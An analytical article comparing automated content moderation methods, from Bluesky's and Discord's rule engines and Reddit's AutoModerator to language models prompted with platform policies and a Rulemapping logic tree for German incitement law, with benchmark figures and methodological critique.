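Each policy-reading model received the full policy, the post's text and its images. The table gives the results on the random posts. The counts follow from the published percentages, which fit a set of 988 posts with 24 violations.

| System | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
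| Gemma 4 | 38 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 34 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the best model nearly tripled Bluesky's F1. This is true of the posts they scored, but Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 violations in the full random set, and three of those six seem to be missing from the comparison. They may have contained video, which the evaluation didn't cover. Counting all six raises Bluesky's recall to 0.22, the figure Singh and colleagues report, and its F1 to 0.36. If Gemini had also caught the three missing posts, its F1 would have been about 0.64, less than twice Bluesky's.

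Bluesky's perfect precision is based on only three flags, so the 95% confidence interval for the true precision runs from about 0.29 to 1. The moderated set gives a much better estimate because it contains 1,000 of Bluesky's labelled posts. Singh and colleagues put precision at 0.90 for the automatic labels and 0.76 for the others, counting a label as correct if the post broke any rule. These averages give each label about equal weight. Weighting the automatic labels by how often Bluesky applied them raises their precision to about 0.96, because "porn" is by far the most common and the annotators agreed with every instance they checked.

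The gap in recall is better supported. Of the 24 violations, Gemini caught 16 and Bluesky caught 3, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Gemini also wrongly flagged 13 harmless posts. Bluesky's users wrote 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day, so Gemini's error rate would produce roughly 49,000 wrong flags a day. An operator might accept this if a flag only added a warning or sent the post to a moderator, but probably not if it deleted the post.

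The other sets separate the systems less clearly than the scores suggest. On the moderated posts, all four models had an F1 of 0.92, and Bluesky scored 0.91 because it had labelled every post in the set. On the near-moderated posts, the models scored between 0.77 and 0.83, and Bluesky scored zero because the researchers had picked only posts without a Bluesky label. The models still did well on this set, with Gemini finding 87% of the violations at a precision of 0.80. None of the four models flagged a safe post.

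### Policy detail, worked examples and safety models

The researchers varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest prompt, at 242 words, contained only the label definitions. Other prompts added Bluesky's community guidelines, which give the reasons for its rules, detailed descriptions of what each label covers and excludes, or both. The detailed descriptions helped most, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. The guidelines alone had a smaller and less consistent effect. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, about 95% of the verdicts on random posts were the same with every prompt, so the gains came from a small number of difficult posts.

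Much of that useful detail came from the rule layer. For the automatic labels, the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet, turn automod's conditions and Hive's class descriptions into policy text. The best prompts therefore contained a prose version of Bluesky's own rules, without the thresholds. The researchers compared two ways of applying those rules, either in code to Hive's scores or through a model that can look at the whole post. The comparison doesn't show that a platform can do without detailed rules.

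Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the guidelines and details with examples, using ten past Bluesky decisions for each label and ten safe posts. They chose the examples in three ways. Typical examples of each label worked best, bringing Gemini's F1 to 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. Examples similar to the post being classified worked worst. Averaged over ten models, the share of harmless random posts flagged was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with similar ones.

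Across all the experiments with examples, 43% of the false alarms were for rudeness. The examples may have contributed to this, since the annotators rejected about half of Bluesky's "rude" labels, and a model that learns from Bluesky's decisions will learn the disputed ones too. Running GPT-5.6 over the benchmark cost about $2,000 with typical examples, compared with $63 with the full policy, and Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times more slowly with examples.

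Two specialised safety models, which companies train to screen chatbot prompts and answers, did badly when Majumdar and colleagues tested them on moderating social media posts. Llama Guard 4, using its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts and flagged 15% of the safe ones. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to 0.24, but Llama 4 Scout, the general model it derives from, reached 0.44 with the same policy.

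Shieldstral, a model designed to accept new policies, caught 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of all the random posts, for an F1 of 0.13. The researchers asked it ten questions per post, one for each label, and counted the post as violating if any answer scored at least 0.5, so false alarms from the ten questions added up. Higher thresholds might have helped. Mistral, the general model they compared it with, had an F1 of 0.35, but it is eight times larger, so specialised training may not explain the whole difference.

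### Which parts of the policy the models cited

After each model judged a moderated post, the researchers asked it to explain its decision and quote the policy passages that supported it. Of the 177 rules the models were given, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3%, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%, and neither cited 40.1%. The figures for Gemini and GPT-5.6 were similar.

Many of the rules had little chance of applying, because the full policy covers copyright, spam, privacy and ban evasion, and the researchers had chosen the posts from nine other categories. The result therefore doesn't show that half the policy was ignored. The quotations are also post-hoc explanations, so they may not show which rules influenced the verdict.

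The citations are more informative when two models disagree. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 tended to cite the same rules about equally often on posts they labelled the same, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.58 on posts they labelled differently. For example, Gemma 4 labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 judged it safe and cited the allowance for provocative political opinion.

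The policy contains both passages but doesn't specify which one should prevail. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and often couldn't agree on which decision was better (kappa = 0.27). A rule layer would force the platform to choose in advance, by either writing the exception into the condition or leaving it out. The citations at least show the platform's staff where the policy needs clarifying.

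### Are fixed rules brittle?

Both papers call rule-based moderation brittle. The random posts offer only limited support for this, because 17 of the 27 violations were in categories that Bluesky doesn't label automatically. Automod caught six of the other ten and none of the 17. Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and they usually see only reported posts. The median "rude" label arrives 8.4 days after the post, compared with 5.5 seconds for "porn". Even perfect image rules would have caught only ten of the 27 violations, for a recall of 0.37. Much of the policy-reading models' advantage therefore comes from running them on every post, text included.

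The 34.6% violation rate among near-moderated posts has the same problem, since a third of the posts used to find them carried labels for rudeness, intolerance or threats. Singh and colleagues' test with the 336 unlabelled images is more useful because it covers only what automod is supposed to catch. The public rules flagged 47 of the images. Two annotators judged the other 289 and found 36 violations that the image system had missed, or 10.7% of the 336.

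In 22 of the 36, a class that automod uses scored at least 0.55 but below its threshold. Singh and colleagues correctly object that automod treats a score of 0.89 for sexual activity the same as a score of 0.10. Any system that turns a score into an action has this problem. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) describe how Facebook hid or deleted comments when classifier scores crossed fixed thresholds, even though comments just above and below each threshold were similar. Automod also handles partial evidence poorly, as rule layers usually do. An image that scores 0.95 for self-harm and 0.89 for sexual activity gets neither label, although it very probably deserves at least one.

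Bluesky could lower the thresholds or add a second one. An example in Hive's *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications* deletes a post automatically above 0.9 and sends it to a moderator between 0.7 and 0.9. The typical near miss for self-harm scored about 0.75, so a similar band would have sent many of those images to a moderator. Singh and colleagues don't report how many of the 253 harmless lookalikes scored in the same range, so it is unclear how many harmless images either change would also flag. Their result therefore shows that the thresholds miss violations, but not that they are set too high.

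The other 14 misses are harder to fix. No class that automod uses came close to its threshold, but classes outside its rules scored at least 0.80. All 14 scored high for "suggestive", and seven scored high for cleavage. Bluesky could add a rule for either class, and because the code is public, anyone can see that such a rule is missing. But a cleavage rule would also label many ordinary photographs, and Hive's "suggestive" class combines sexual poses with swimwear and shirtless men, so no threshold on it can reliably separate sexual poses from ordinary beach photos. To separate them, Bluesky would need Hive to split the class or another model to detect sexual poses.

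## Discord: a rule engine that calls models

Bluesky moved its rules to Osprey, an engine that came from Discord. Nearly 100 million people use Discord's chat service every day, according to Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*. Discord gave Osprey's code to ROOST, a nonprofit that maintains open-source safety tools. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* lists Bluesky and the chat network Matrix as other users. An Osprey rule can combine a model's score with any other data the platform has about an account, whereas Bluesky's image rules did little more than compare scores with thresholds.

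### From an action to a verdict

In *Osprey*, Miller and Ayu describe how Discord's rule engine, also called Osprey, evaluates an action, which is any event the platform wants to check, such as a login or a message. Discord's software sends Osprey a record of the action with named fields, and Osprey extracts features from it, such as the sender's ID. Other features come from small programs, called user-defined functions, that can fetch data from another service or call a trained model. One sends data to a link-spam model and gets back a score between 0 and 1.

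Osprey then evaluates its rules. Each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. A separate statement lists the rules that can trigger an effect, such as labelling the account a spammer, and any one of them is enough. Discord's software waits for a verdict such as "reject" for some actions, while for others it carries on and Osprey applies any effects afterwards.

Here is a small rule in simplified form, with thresholds made up for the example:

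```
new_account_link_spam =
    link_spam_score >= 0.90
    AND account_age_hours < 24

if new_account_link_spam:
    label the user "likely_spammer" for 7 days
    verdict = "reject"
```

Suppose an account created two and a half hours ago sends a link that the model scores at 0.94. Osprey would leave a record roughly like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| action | send_message |
| user_id | 4471 |
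| link_domain | example.com |
| link_spam_score | 0.94 |
| account_age_hours | 2.5 |
| new_account_link_spam | true |
| label added | likely_spammer, expires in 7 days |
| verdict | reject |

A staff member can see which conditions held and check the account's age in the database. The link-spam score may still be wrong, but whatever the score, the second condition prevents this rule from rejecting messages from accounts more than a day old.

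A missing score is harder to notice. ROOST's documentation for rule writers, *Osprey Rules*, warns that Osprey normally skips any rule that uses a missing value, along with any other rule that depends on it. If the link-spam model stopped returning scores, the example rule would silently stop working and the spam would go through. Rule writers can guard against this with a condition that checks for missing values.

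### What "readable" means with 2,288 rules

In December 2025, Discord was running about 400 million actions a day through Osprey, with 204 action types, 2,288 rules and 99 user-defined functions. Miller and Ayu write that the average action triggers about 500 rules. They presumably mean that Osprey evaluates that many, since they also describe most actions as benign. That would be about 200 billion rule evaluations a day.

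Single rules are easy enough to read. Chang describes a Bluesky rule against T-shirt spam that labels new accounts from high-risk countries as spammers if they use a known spam domain. The rule is about 20 lines long, and Chang expects colleagues who have never programmed to understand it. If Discord's rules are about as long, the full set runs to about 46,000 lines.

Even someone who read all the rules would have trouble predicting what they do together, because rules affect one another through labels. In one of ROOST's examples, a rule labels an account a likely spammer for sending too many direct messages, and another rule uses that label to determine when to warn people about the account. Someone reading only the second rule can't tell what counts as a likely spammer. The label may have come from any of several rules, including one that staff have since deleted, or from a staff member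 who added it by hand.

Labels also make the order of events matter, so two identical messages sent a minute apart can get different verdicts. Osprey adds new labels only after it has evaluated all the rules for an action, which means a label triggered by one message can affect the verdict on the next message but not on the first.

Some rules look active but have no effect. A rule only computes a result, and it does nothing to anyone until a separate statement connects it to an effect. A rule may also depend on a field that the platform's software no longer sends, in which case Osprey skips it every time. Staff can search for rules that never come out true, but only someone who knows why such a rule exists can tell whether it is obsolete or guards against a rare attack. A documented Osprey rule has a name, conditions and a plain-language description, but no field for an owner, which a platform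 would be wise to add.

Small errors also add up across rules. Suppose each of the 500 rules wrongly fires on one action in a million, and no two misfire on the same action. Together they would hit one action in 2,000, or about 200,000 a day at Discord's volume. That averages fewer than 100 a day for each of the 2,288 rules, so a reviewer checking rules one at a time might find nothing alarming.

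A person can read any one rule and use the log to find which rules fired in a given case, but with this many rules, nobody can predict from their text alone how the whole set will treat a new message.

### Correcting a bad rule

Mistakes are at least quick to correct. Discord can send new rules to the running system without releasing new software. It designed Osprey so that rules take effect in minutes, whereas retraining an end-to-end classifier typically takes weeks. Bluesky's analysts used to need an engineer for every rule change. They now write rules themselves, and Bluesky produces 22 a month, up from 13.

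Suppose the link-spam model starts giving high scores to a charity's new donation page. An analyst can add an exception for the charity's domain. Osprey stores features and rule results in a searchable database, so she can then find past actions where "new_account_link_spam" was true and the link led to that domain, and remove the labels.

That list contains every case the rule matched, which may be more than the cases it decided. If another spam rule also fired on a message, Osprey would have rejected that message without the bad rule. The bad rule may also have done harm indirectly, since other rules could have acted on the "likely_spammer" label during the following week. Osprey's search can find the action that added a label but not the accounts that already had one, so the analyst has to check each rule that uses the label. Renaming a rule can disrupt searches of its history, and searches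 reach back only as far as the platform keeps its records. Cassidy James (2026) notes in *ROOST at FOSDEM 2026* that keeping records longer requires more computing resources.

Staff can also use the log to test a rule before it affects anyone. The log records a rule's result even if the rule has no effects attached, so an analyst can run it for a day and see whom it would have caught.

### Why platforms keep rules secret

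This audit trail is for Discord's staff, who need permission and a proper reason to open some records because these can contain sensitive user data. Discord argues that the best safety tools "shouldn't be corporate secrets", and it runs the same engine that anyone can download. But it has not published its full set of rules and functions, so a user who installs Osprey can't use it to find out why Discord rejected her message. The only reason Miller and Ayu hint at is that some functions depend heavily on Discord's internal databases. Bluesky was more direct about its older engine, saying it kept the working copy private to protect its methods.

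Secrecy does make evasion harder. A spammer who knew about the 24-hour condition in the example could create accounts in advance and use them on the second day. But the protection weakens over time, because spammers can send test messages from throwaway accounts and see which get through. Researchers have also inferred some Reddit communities' criteria from the removals. Some rules work even when everyone knows them. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), a study of one Reddit community, describes a 24-hour wait before new accounts can post. A spammer can wait 24 hours, but has to wait again after every ban.

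Secret rules are hard on people who have done nothing wrong, because they can't point to a mistake in a rule they have never seen. Explanations may also improve behaviour. In the forum thread *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, PhineasGage (2019) quotes the researcher Shagun Jhaver's conclusion that an educational approach to moderation can improve communities. Jhaver had compared removal explanations with users' later behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. The connection may not be causal, since communities that explain their removals probably differ in other ways too.

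A platform can also give the reason for a decision without publishing the rule. If it said "Your account was new and our software took the link for spam", an honest user could reply that the link leads to a charity, and a spammer would learn little he couldn't guess. Exact thresholds and lists of watched domains are much more useful to spammers than to anyone else, so the case for keeping those secret is stronger.

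### AutoModerator and its volunteers

Reddit's AutoModerator is a rule layer that volunteer moderators write for their own communities. Each rule checks a post for words or patterns, can add conditions such as the age of the account, and specifies an action such as removal. Chad Birch, a Reddit moderator, developed AutoModerator in 2013, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. It removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of everything moderators removed, according to *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022). More recently, Reddit put the automated share of moderators' removals at 68.6%, which includes removals by other moderation apps.

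Song and colleagues surveyed 50 moderators and interviewed five of them about maintaining these rules. False positives were especially hard to find, so a rule can look more precise than it is. Users report bad posts that AutoModerator misses, but a good post that it removes disappears, and moderators learn of the mistake only if the author complains or somebody searches the log, which one interviewee admitted to doing rarely.

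The moderators also had no proper way to test a rule in advance. Two of them tested rules by posting made-up examples from fake accounts. When a rule misfired, they struggled to work out how to fix it, or even which part had caused the problem. One moderator who considered himself an expert sometimes couldn't find the word that had triggered a removal, though anyone on his team could read the word list.

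ModSandbox, the tool that Song and colleagues built in response, runs a draft rule on a community's existing posts and uses a language model to pick out likely mistakes. It helped the ten moderators who tried it write more precise rules. But rules still need upkeep, because users misspell banned words and moderators then have to add the new spellings. This work can depend on very few people, such as the two moderators who were responsible for the whole setup in r/unpopularopinion. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) says that the person who wrote a community's rules may have disappeared years ago.

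Moderators can have AutoModerator send posts to a review queue, but reviewing them still takes work. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators and found that most regularly left the queue to look up the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions.

A trained model may do better than some of these rules. Reddit's Reputation Filter combines many signals about an account, while AutoModerator's limits use account age and karma, Reddit's reputation points. Reddit says moderators reverse the filter's removals less often than removals based on those limits, but reversals include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

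### Rules, labels or prompts

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared rules with two other ways to filter comments, in an experiment with 37 people who had no programming experience. The participants, most of them undergraduates, imagined that they ran a YouTube channel flooded with comments about gun control. Each marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", then had 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order, to build a filter that would make the same choices. They wrote rules from lists of phrases in one system, labelled examples to train a small classifier in another, and wrote instructions for GPT-4 in the third.

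The table shows the average differences between the finished filters. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Prompts minus labels | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Rules minus labels | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts caught far more unwanted comments than rules did, at about the same precision. One participant explained that a rule needs all 1,000 words he doesn't want to see, while GPT-4 can generalise from ten. Another tried to remove personal attacks on organisations with a rule that required one phrase from a list of attacks and one from a list of organisations. It didn't work well because AND only checks that both appear in the comment, not that the attack is aimed at the organisation.

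The short time limit favoured prompts, since moderators may work on a set of rules for years. The prompts' lead over rules in F1 fell from 0.155 after five minutes to 0.105 after fifteen. That drop could be partly chance, but the rules' recall was still rising at the end, whereas the prompts had reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average.

The participants had no clear favourite. Some preferred rules because they could see why a comment had disappeared, including one who thought prompts were better at catching unwanted comments. GPT-4 removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and its user could not find a reason. It also kept comments that another participant had pasted into the prompt as examples of what to remove. Several participants ended up writing prompts that resembled rules, with lists of banned words.

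GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably follow instructions more reliably. The rules were also weaker than Discord's because they could only match phrases, not call a model. Wang and colleagues chose the comments so that about half would be toxic, which makes precision look higher than it would be on an ordinary site.

Reddit has since moved toward prompts. In August 2026 it announced a wider release of Rules Hub, in which language models judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that more than 700 communities had tested it. Rules Hub and other new tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but AutoModerator will keep its other functions. Moderators choose whether a suspected violation goes to review or is removed automatically. According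 to Reddit, as quoted by Social Media Today, they can also preview a rule before enabling it and review logs afterwards. These features should help with the testing problem that Song and colleagues found.

Debugging may get harder, though. A moderator can fix a keyword rule by deleting the word that made it misfire, but there is no such simple fix when a model misreads a rule's intent. Better models may also not settle the hardest cases. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined cases on which Reddit's moderators disagreed, almost half of which involved automated decisions. Even state-of-the-art language models struggled with them, and the paper concluded that such cases are inherently harder to decide and need expert human moderators.

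## German incitement law: a logic tree with language models answering its questions

Software that applies criminal law has to work with the legislature's wording, whereas Reddit's moderators can rewrite a rule that causes trouble. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with three months to five years in prison. In May 2026, von Cossel tested a hybrid system on this offence. The system uses a method called Rulemapping, which splits the offence into yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question, and code combines the answers into a verdict. With the three best models, precision was roughly twice that of the same models when prompted for a verdict directly.

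### Statutes as programs

In 1986, long before language models, a group at Imperial College published a version of the British Nationality Act as a program. They wrote it in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. One objection was that legal language has "open texture", meaning many terms are vague and depend on context. A program can calculate from two dates whether a limitation period has expired, but no formula determines whether a post could disturb the public peace.

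Critics also complained that the group had not consulted legal experts enough, a common problem with such systems because the people who knew the law rarely knew how to program. Rulemapping began as an answer to this problem. Lawyers draw the logic of a statute as a tree on a screen, without writing code. German courts, law firms and public agencies have used this version for more than two decades.

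The newer version uses language models to handle open texture. The lawyer who builds the tree decides which questions need a model and which ones ordinary code can answer from structured records. A social media post is free text, so here a model answers every question.

### Six questions and a verdict

In simplified form, the offence looks like this:

```
punishable = attack AND public_peace AND target

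attack = incites hatred
         OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures

target = national, racial, religious or ethnic group
         OR section of the population
         OR individual attacked for belonging to one of these
```

The model must answer each of the six questions at the bottom of the tree separately, with a yes or no. Each question comes with a short legal note that an expert condenses from court decisions and from the commentaries German judges routinely consult. Code then combines the answers using the tree's logic.

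One post in the test data refers to ethnic Germans as potatoes, a derogatory slang term. It describes them as degenerate and less than human, and declares that they deserve to be exterminated and replaced. Von Cossel works through the post by hand:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incites hatred? | not needed | The next answer is enough |
| Calls for violent or arbitrary measures? | yes | It calls for the group's destruction |
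| Could disturb the public peace? | no | A majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion |
| National, racial, religious or ethnic group? | yes | Germans are a national group |
| Section of the population? | yes | Germans are about 90% of residents, so not everyone |
| Individual attacked as a member? | not needed | The target condition already holds |

The post meets the conditions for attack and target but fails on public peace, so the verdict is "not punishable".

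Many readers will find that verdict surprising. Those who dispute it can see from the tree that it depends on one legal claim about majorities, which von Cossel takes from a commentary. If a court rejected that claim, an expert could rewrite the note for the public-peace question without changing anything else.

As in other hybrid systems, the model's answers remain opaque. An auditor can't tell why it answered "no", or whether it used the note at all. Von Cossel also acknowledges that the method moves bias into the expert's choices about the tree and its notes. A badly condensed commentary would affect every post.

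### The same models with and without the tree

The test posts come from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022). Its 1,000 German posts come from social media, court cases, anti-hate initiatives and an older set of tweets, and include 157 that volunteers invented. Two paid laypeople labelled the legal elements of each post, such as whether it attacked a protected group and whether it incited violence, and those labels determine whether the post counts as "punishable". Von Cossel's main test used the 868 posts on which both laypeople reached the same verdict, and his second test used 102 posts that a lawyer had labelled.

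He compared the tree with two ordinary prompts. The long one contained the statute, definitions of every element, a prose description of the logic, and an instruction to reason step by step in the style of a German legal opinion. The short one contained only the question of whether the post was punishable under section 130(1). The table gives precision and then recall on the 868 posts.

| Model | Tree | Long prompt | Short prompt |
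|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

The tree raised precision for every model but lowered recall for most, so part of the gain could come from flagging fewer posts overall. Mistral Large is the best evidence against that explanation, because it found 89% of the punishable posts whether it used the tree or the short prompt. The published rates imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. On that estimate, Mistral wrongly flagged about 12 posts with the tree and about 130 with the short prompt.

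The long prompt contained the same legal material as the tree and described the same logic, yet its precision never exceeded 0.49, so legal information alone was not enough. With the tree, the models answered the questions separately and code computed the verdict. The experiment doesn't show which of these two differences mattered more.

Only three of the six models worked well with the tree. GPT-5 mini found about 11 of the 80 punishable posts, and its F1 fell to 0.23, from 0.49 with the short prompt. The tree requires all three conditions, so a model that applies a single question too strictly can miss many punishable posts. Von Cossel attributes GPT-5 mini's failure to its general caution. The public-peace question is a likely cause, because it is vague and, unlike the questions about attack and target, has no alternative that could satisfy the condition after a "no".

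DeepSeek V3, by contrast, found 91% of the punishable posts, but more than half its flags were wrong. The tree had been built and tuned with GPT-4o, and these results suggest that an operator who changes the model needs to retest the whole system, even if no rule has changed.

### Thirteen flags on the lawyer's posts

The lawyer judged only nine of the 102 posts in the second test punishable. GPT-4o's results were:

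| Method | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 8 | 5 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Long prompt | 9 | 22 | 9/31 = 0.29 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Short prompt | 9 | 16 | 9/25 = 0.36 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.53 |

The drop from 22 to 5 wrong flags among 93 lawful posts is too large to attribute to chance. The difference in recall comes from a single post, which is very weak evidence. With nine positives, a measured recall of 0.89 is compatible with a true recall from about 0.52 to nearly 1.

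Precision was much lower here than in the main test, falling from 0.83 to 0.62 for GPT-4o and from 0.86 to 0.53 for Mistral Large, although about 9% of posts were punishable in both sets. A probable reason is that the main test left out the 132 posts on which the laypeople disagreed, which likely include many of the hardest cases. An operator would have to decide those posts too, so the lower figures are probably closer to the precision it would get, even though each is based on 15 or fewer flagged posts.

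### Offensive or illegal

Von Cossel blames the prompted models' false alarms on "scope drift", in which a model asked whether a post is illegal effectively judges whether it is offensive. He traces this to training data, where labels for toxicity are far more common than labels for illegality, by about nine to one in one German dataset.

Holocaust denial is his clearest example. German law bans it in section 130(3), but the task covered only section 130(1). Most of the prompted models still flagged posts for Holocaust denial, sometimes when a post only mentioned it. The tree has no question about Holocaust denial, so a model answering the tree's questions can't flag a post for that alone.

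A post can be offensive without being illegal. Zufall and colleagues included 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abuse or insult, and fewer than 1% were punishable under their scheme. A model that classed all abusive posts as criminal would be wrong about nearly all of these tweets.

It is less clear whether scope drift explains the whole improvement, because requiring three conditions at once tends to reduce false alarms whatever their cause. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) also reports that models relied on their pretraining more than on the laws supplied to them, but those models tended to be too reluctant to call a post prosecutable. This reliance can evidently lead to errors in either direction.

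The tree can't fully prevent the confusion either, since a model may still treat "offensive" as meaning "incites hatred" when answering a single question. This may have happened with DeepSeek.

### Labels that follow a slightly different law

Zufall and colleagues based their annotation scheme on an EU framework decision, which sets a minimum standard for national laws against incitement. The decision lets member states limit punishment to conduct likely to disturb public order. Section 130(1) contains such a condition, but the annotation scheme leaves it out.

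The laypeople therefore never answered the question that decided the potato post. Under the dataset's logic, a post that attacks a national group and incites violence is punishable even if that group is the majority. A system that followed von Cossel's legal analysis could be marked wrong. Some of the tree's apparent errors, including GPT-5 mini's, may reflect this difference between the dataset's logic and the legal analysis.

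The scheme also treats "refugees" and "foreigners" as too general to be protected groups, while German law can protect refugees as a section of the population. Correct flags could therefore be counted as false alarms. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because the two papers seem to count punishable posts differently. Von Cossel's results imply about 80 among 868 posts, while the percentages Zufall and colleagues report add up to about 39 among all 1,000. Perhaps von Cossel counted attacks on a wider range of groups.

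The labels were also built from answers to small questions, much like the tree's verdicts, which may favour the tree over a model that forms one overall judgment. However, a pilot with 156 invented posts supports building labels this way. Laypeople who read section 130 and judged each post directly agreed very little. When laypeople answered smaller questions instead, they agreed more with one another and with public prosecutors, who had judged the posts from their legal training.

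Even so, the smaller questions didn't remove the vagueness. On the full dataset, Cohen's kappa between the two laypeople was 0.53 for whether a post attacked a protected group, 0.11 for whether it incited hatred, and 0.33 for the resulting verdict. If people given the same instructions barely agree on what incites hatred, a model's "yes" to that question is also open to challenge.

Von Cossel has an interest in the outcome. He is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group as well as a Max Planck Institute, and the experiment ran on proprietary commercial software. He published the system's verdict on every post, so outsiders can check his totals, but they must get the posts from the dataset's creators.

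### What the tree costs

A legal researcher with experience in formal rules, but no particular expertise in section 130, took about three hours to read up on the offence, draw the tree and write the notes. Refining the tree on about 50 other posts took another four to five hours. By comparison, Meta's teams spend months collecting a few thousand expert labels.

The tree covers only part of Section 130. The section has seven more subsections with five further variants of the offence, and a platform would also need trees for threats, insults and other offences in each country where it applies local law. Von Cossel accepts that this limits how far the method can scale. He suggests that language models could draft new trees for experts to check.

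The tree also requires several model calls per post. To reduce the number, he proposes screening posts with the short prompt and sending only the flagged ones to the tree. With GPT-o1, the short prompt caught essentially all the punishable posts and flagged about 235 of the 868, so the tree would have had to examine only a little over a quarter of them. Recall would still be no higher than with the tree alone, because the tree could still reject punishable posts that the short prompt had flagged.

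### Trained models as the missing comparison

Von Cossel compared the tree only with prompts. Four years earlier, Zufall and colleagues had tested trained BERT models on the same posts. A model trained to predict the verdict directly had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. When they trained separate models for the target and the conduct and combined them with a decision tree, precision fell to 0.41 and recall rose to 0.43. F1 changed little, from 0.39 to 0.42.

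Splitting the problem therefore lowered precision here, although it raised precision with the language models. A lack of examples probably explains much of this, since only 14 posts were labelled as inciting hatred and the model trained to recognise that element almost always failed.

A 2026 competition called GermEval included a larger test, which was to find tweets that meet the criteria for insult or defamation in sections 185 to 187 of the same criminal code. Its 3,263 tweets were labelled using another scheme of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target is a living person or a specific group, and whether the statement is an opinion or a factual claim. About 13% of the tweets were labelled positive.

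*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) compared a single prompt containing all six steps with separate prompts and code that combined their answers. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criminally relevant posts and for all other posts. Across four open models, separate prompts averaged 0.59 and the single prompt 0.56. Three models did better with separate prompts, but the strongest, Gemma-4 26B, scored 0.72 with the single prompt and 0.69 with separate ones.

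Gnadt and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which is much newer than von Cossel's models. Its macro-F1 was 0.44 when the prompt gave only the titles of the offences, and 0.72 with separate questions and worked examples. Because the questions and examples changed together, we can't attribute the improvement to the questions alone. Overall, splitting the task helped far less in this study than in the Rulemapping experiment, possibly because Gnadt and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning and used legal instructions much simpler than an expert's curated notes.

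Training did at least as well as most of the prompts. After training on the labelled tweets, the small Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.74, slightly above the best result from a larger model given examples chosen for each post. The trained model had higher precision than the larger one (0.70 versus 0.45) but lower recall (0.43 versus 0.74). It would therefore be better suited to removing posts automatically, while the larger model would be more useful for finding cases for a human to review.

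The winners, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), trained many more models. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, they had nine trained models vote on each tweet and reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on the hidden defamation test, compared with 0.74 for the best entry from Gnadt and colleagues. Training beat optimised prompts for every model they tried. Even the largest, with 128 billion parameters, gained 13 points from training on the defamation task.

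This is strong evidence that an operator with a few hundred positive examples should try a trained classifier before assuming that a legal tree will be more accurate. Nobody entered Rulemapping in the competition, though, so the result doesn't compare the two directly. The winning system also needed far more preparation, with 469 trained models and about 4,000 hours of GPU time across four tasks, and its nine votes don't show which element of the offence a post met. A tree is most attractive when a law is new, labels are scarce or someone will have to defend each decision.

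### A platform's policy as yes-or-no questions

LinkedIn had already compared a similar hybrid with trained classifiers, using company-style policies instead of a statute. *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (2023) divided a spam policy into 17 themes, such as gambling, weapons and cryptocurrency. Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues trained a language model to answer a question about each theme, and separate logic combined the answers.

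To save computation, the system first checks whether a post promotes or tries to sell illegal or regulated goods or services. If not, it clears the post without further checks. The remaining posts go through the 17 theme questions, and one "yes" is enough to mark a post as spam. For hate speech, the logic requires both hateful language and a reference to a trait such as race, religion or disability.

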